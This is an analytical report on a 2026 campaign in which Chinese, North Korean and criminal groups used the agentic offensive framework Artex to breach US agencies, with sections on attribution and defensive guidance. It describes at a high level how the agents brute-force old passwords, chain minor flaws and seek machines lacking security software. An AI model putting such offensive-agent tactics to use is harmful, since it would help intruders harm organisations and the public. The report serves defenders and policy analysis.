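On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used Artex. Three are Chinese state groups: Storm-0940, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. US agencies blame Salt Typhoon for breaking into at least nine telecoms companies in 2024. Two others are North Korean. The sixth, Storm-3358, attacks financial companies for money, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). None of the six is Russian or Iranian, but Microsoft listed the groups as examples and may know of others.

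Microsoft found that Artex uses existing tools and techniques and by default does nothing to hide (Greig's *Microsoft*, 2026). It tries many things in quick succession, producing a burst of traffic that defenders can recognise. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes this as trading stealth for speed. According to Constantin, Joe Lin was talking about tools like this one when he said that speed also reduces depth.

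This fits the trade-off that Maschmeyer described in Russia's attacks on Ukraine. Artex made it much easier to attack quickly and at scale, but left its users easy to notice. A spy who wants to stay in a network for five years, as Volt Typhoon did, would have good reason to avoid its standard form. But being noticed matters less to a hacker who has copied the data before anyone reacts.

One campaign may be an exception to the pattern of familiar techniques. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn, a similar agent tool, to discover a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw) while breaking into several universities in Asia (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

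### The breaches at US agencies

In late November, news organisations reported a series of intrusions into US government systems. Officials acknowledged some of them but gave few details, and most claims about who was responsible come from anonymous sources.

| System | What is established | What officials or other sources suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source intelligence system used by the CIA and at least two other spy agencies | Hackers got in and exposed unclassified data | China-linked hackers, probably using Artex |
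| The FBI's National Crime Information Center | An incident occurred, and the FBI is investigating | China-linked hackers using Artex |
| Department of Agriculture | An incident took some internal applications offline | China-linked hackers using Artex |
| The Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command | Nothing officially confirmed | An intruder using Artex |

The spy agencies use the system to find intelligence in public and commercial material, such as social media and satellite images. The breach affected the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. An ODNI official said the breach had not disrupted any critical capabilities.

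Reports disagree about how sensitive the systems were. The search and social media headline for The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* calls some of them "classified." AsiaOne calls them "sensitive networks." People familiar with the spy agencies' breach told the New York Times and CyberScoop that it had not involved classified information. Their account is the most direct, so "classified" is probably a mistake.

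Unclassified data can still be valuable. In Starks (2026), *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, the security adviser Ben Bernstein points out that a foreign government could learn what American analysts are searching for, and therefore what they don't yet know.

The FBI database may matter more to ordinary people, because police forces across the country use it to share information on warrants, fugitives and missing people. The intrusion took place on 19 November, according to Greig's *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (2026). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, declined to give details because of the investigation (Starks, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*, 2026). Nobody has said publicly what the hackers took.

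The claim about the Cyber Defense Command is the weakest of the four. It comes from a Nextgov/FCW report that Stanciuc (2026) relays in *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*. The Treasury, Transportation and Justice departments also disclosed breaches that autumn, but the similar timing is not evidence of the same attacker or tool.

### How strong the case against China is

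When the New York Times first reported the breach of the spy agencies' system on 24 November, investigators did not know who was responsible. Two people said that early signs, including the use of Artex, suggested China. On 4 December the newspaper reported that officials had become "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into that system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Some officials and outside experts thought China-linked hackers had probably also used Artex against the FBI database and the Agriculture Department.

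The use of Artex by itself is weak evidence of Chinese responsibility, because North Korean hackers and ordinary criminals use it too. Suppose an investigator puts the chance that China was responsible at 50 percent, and thinks Chinese state hackers are twice as likely as other suspects to choose Artex. Finding Artex should then raise the estimate to only 67 percent. Officials presumably had better evidence by December, but they did not publish it. SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, gave the New York Times research based on a server the hackers appeared to have rented.

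China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters about the December report. Beijing routinely denies such accusations, and in October a foreign ministry spokesperson denied any knowledge of the earlier Artex attacks. Hackers linked to China could be government employees, contractors or people acting on their own and hoping to sell what they found.

The broader claim that Chinese state groups use Artex is much better supported. Microsoft and CrowdStrike reached this conclusion separately while studying different groups. The FBI also published technical traces of Artex attacks, which Anthropic did not do for GTG-1002. A reader could therefore reasonably doubt the attribution of a particular breach and still accept that Chinese state hackers now use AI agents.

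### Outages that hackers did not cause

Much of the alarm that November was about a series of disruptions in the United States. From 12 November, Americans lost access to Microsoft 365, several banks had problems, and the Federal Aviation Administration briefly stopped flights nationwide. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that Artex had caused any of these disruptions, although it was natural to connect them because the FBI published its Artex advisory the day after they began. Officials blamed the halt to flights on router maintenance.

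US officials said that in some cases AI was uncovering flaws that needed quick patches, and CyberScoop reported a growing consensus that this patching had contributed to the outages. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, predicted more outages.

If that explanation is right, preparing for attacks caused some of the autumn's most visible disruption. The patches may still have been the right choice, since a few hours without email may be better than a stolen database. But the disruption would support plant operators' concerns about installing patches in a hurry.

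### How the predictions compare with events

These events provide the first good test of the warnings about attackers' behaviour. Tests of models had shown only what attackers could do.

| Prediction | What had happened by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies, June: months, not years | Correct. Attackers were using Artex by August |
| Threat Beat, June: foreign adversaries could use frontier abilities at scale in three to five months | Large state campaigns did begin in that period, but on cheaper models |
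| OpenAI and over 100 others, August: attacks far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months | More widespread, with little sign of greater sophistication |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | Correct so far. Operators still chose targets and stepped in |
| Meserole, June: attacks would spread to small water, energy and health operators | Unclear. CISA reports incidents at critical infrastructure organisations but does not describe them |
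| Panetta and others: attacks that cut off power or water | None reported in connection with these tools |

The warnings were right that states would soon use agents at scale. In late November, companies that help breach victims told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Clayton said that breaches were common and no cause for alarm. They were common, but an increase of that size is a good reason for concern. Americans polled in June and September had reported no such rise, so it was either recent or concentrated among organisations.

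The warnings were less accurate about how the attacks would work. Many focused on frontier models that could discover unknown flaws and combine them. The attackers mostly used known weaknesses, and the model they used most was cheap and available to anyone. They did not need to wait for open-weight models to catch up with Mythos Preview, because a moderately capable agent that can try thousands of old passwords and flaws is already useful.

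None of the accounts of these campaigns describes lasting disruption. ConnectWise shut down some services, and the Agriculture Department took applications offline, but the hackers seem mostly to have wanted information or money. This fits the view that states have a strong reason to use AI for espionage and much less reason to use it for sabotage in peacetime. It is weak evidence about what they would do during a war, and intruders who copy files now may be able to delete them later.

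### Whether early access could have prevented this

Early access to the best models would probably not have stopped most of these intrusions. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview mainly to look for software flaws, but Vapor Panda got into the Greek mail server with four-year-old keys. Even a perfect search of the server's code would not have prevented this, because somebody had to know that the keys were still valid and replace them.

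Restricting the best models would not have stopped the attackers either. They mostly used DeepSeek, which neither Anthropic's limited release nor the US export controls in June covered. Artex also works with Claude and GPT, so American companies should keep checking whether their customers use it. But if they close a hacker's account, the hacker can connect Artex to another model within minutes.

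Early access may still have prevented some attacks without anyone noticing. For example, attackers with capable agents might have found some of the flaws in Firefox if Mozilla had not fixed them first. Attackers may have relied on old passwords partly because new flaws had become harder to find, although old passwords were also the easier choice. A defender with a better model might have found a flaw like the zero-day that Amazon reported before attackers did.

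Ordinary security measures worked where defenders had them. Account lockouts blocked most of Storm-0940's guesses. The FBI's advisory describes an Artex intrusion in which security software on the victim's machines stopped the agent from moving to the most important servers. It also says an agent looked for computers without such software, so partial coverage is much less useful than full coverage.

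Defenders can also use the tool for its original purpose, security testing. A hospital could connect Artex or a similar program to a cheap model to find out which of its old passwords still work. The FBI now recommends automated testing of this kind, because occasional tests by people only measure how well a network resists attackers who work at human speed.

One reason ordinary security is less reassuring than it sounds is that attackers can go after more targets. If every organisation halved its chance of being breached, Vapor Panda would have got into four or five of its targets instead of nine, but it could have made up the difference by attacking 400. Better security clearly helps the organisation that has it, but the total number of breaches may keep rising.

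The second is that even spy agencies evidently do not follow this familiar advice perfectly. Officials have not said how the hackers entered the federal systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether a patch, a new password or something more difficult would have kept them out. There was time for the simple measures, since Vapor Panda's campaign began almost four months after the Five Eyes statement and replacing a key usually takes hours or days.

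### The government's response

CISA's alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), says that these tools change the speed of attacks and the number of organisations they reach, but not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target. The agency's advice closely resembles the Five Eyes list from June, but adds that defenders should watch for sudden bursts of automated activity. CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached.

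On 1 December Patel promoted Countershift, the FBI's six-step approach to making organisations more resilient and getting them to report intrusions sooner (Zurier, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, 2026). Four days later the FBI published another notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It warns that Artex is one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks, and that government and law enforcement are among the targets. A Trump executive order tells agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026), so the title does not mean that the tools are cleverer than people.

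Some of the advice in the December notice is more specific to AI. It recommends first fixing weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, instead of working down a general list of severe flaws, because agents are good at combining several minor mistakes. It also recommends cutting off stolen accounts and infected machines automatically and having staff review the decision afterwards. A small company that has someone watching its network for 40 hours a week leaves it unwatched 76 percent of the time, and a three-hour intrusion could easily be over before anyone arrives.

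Automatic shutdowns can also do harm. A bank that locks a customer's account by mistake can usually apologise, but a hospital should be much more careful about letting software disconnect a patient's monitor. A sensible compromise is to automate steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a login, and leave the others to a person who can be reached at night.

Trump removed his national cyber director after criticism over the outages and chose Kirsten Davies as the replacement. While she awaits Senate confirmation, Clayton is doing that job and running ODNI, one of the agencies whose data the hackers reached. CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, described the December report as "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA after its staff cuts.
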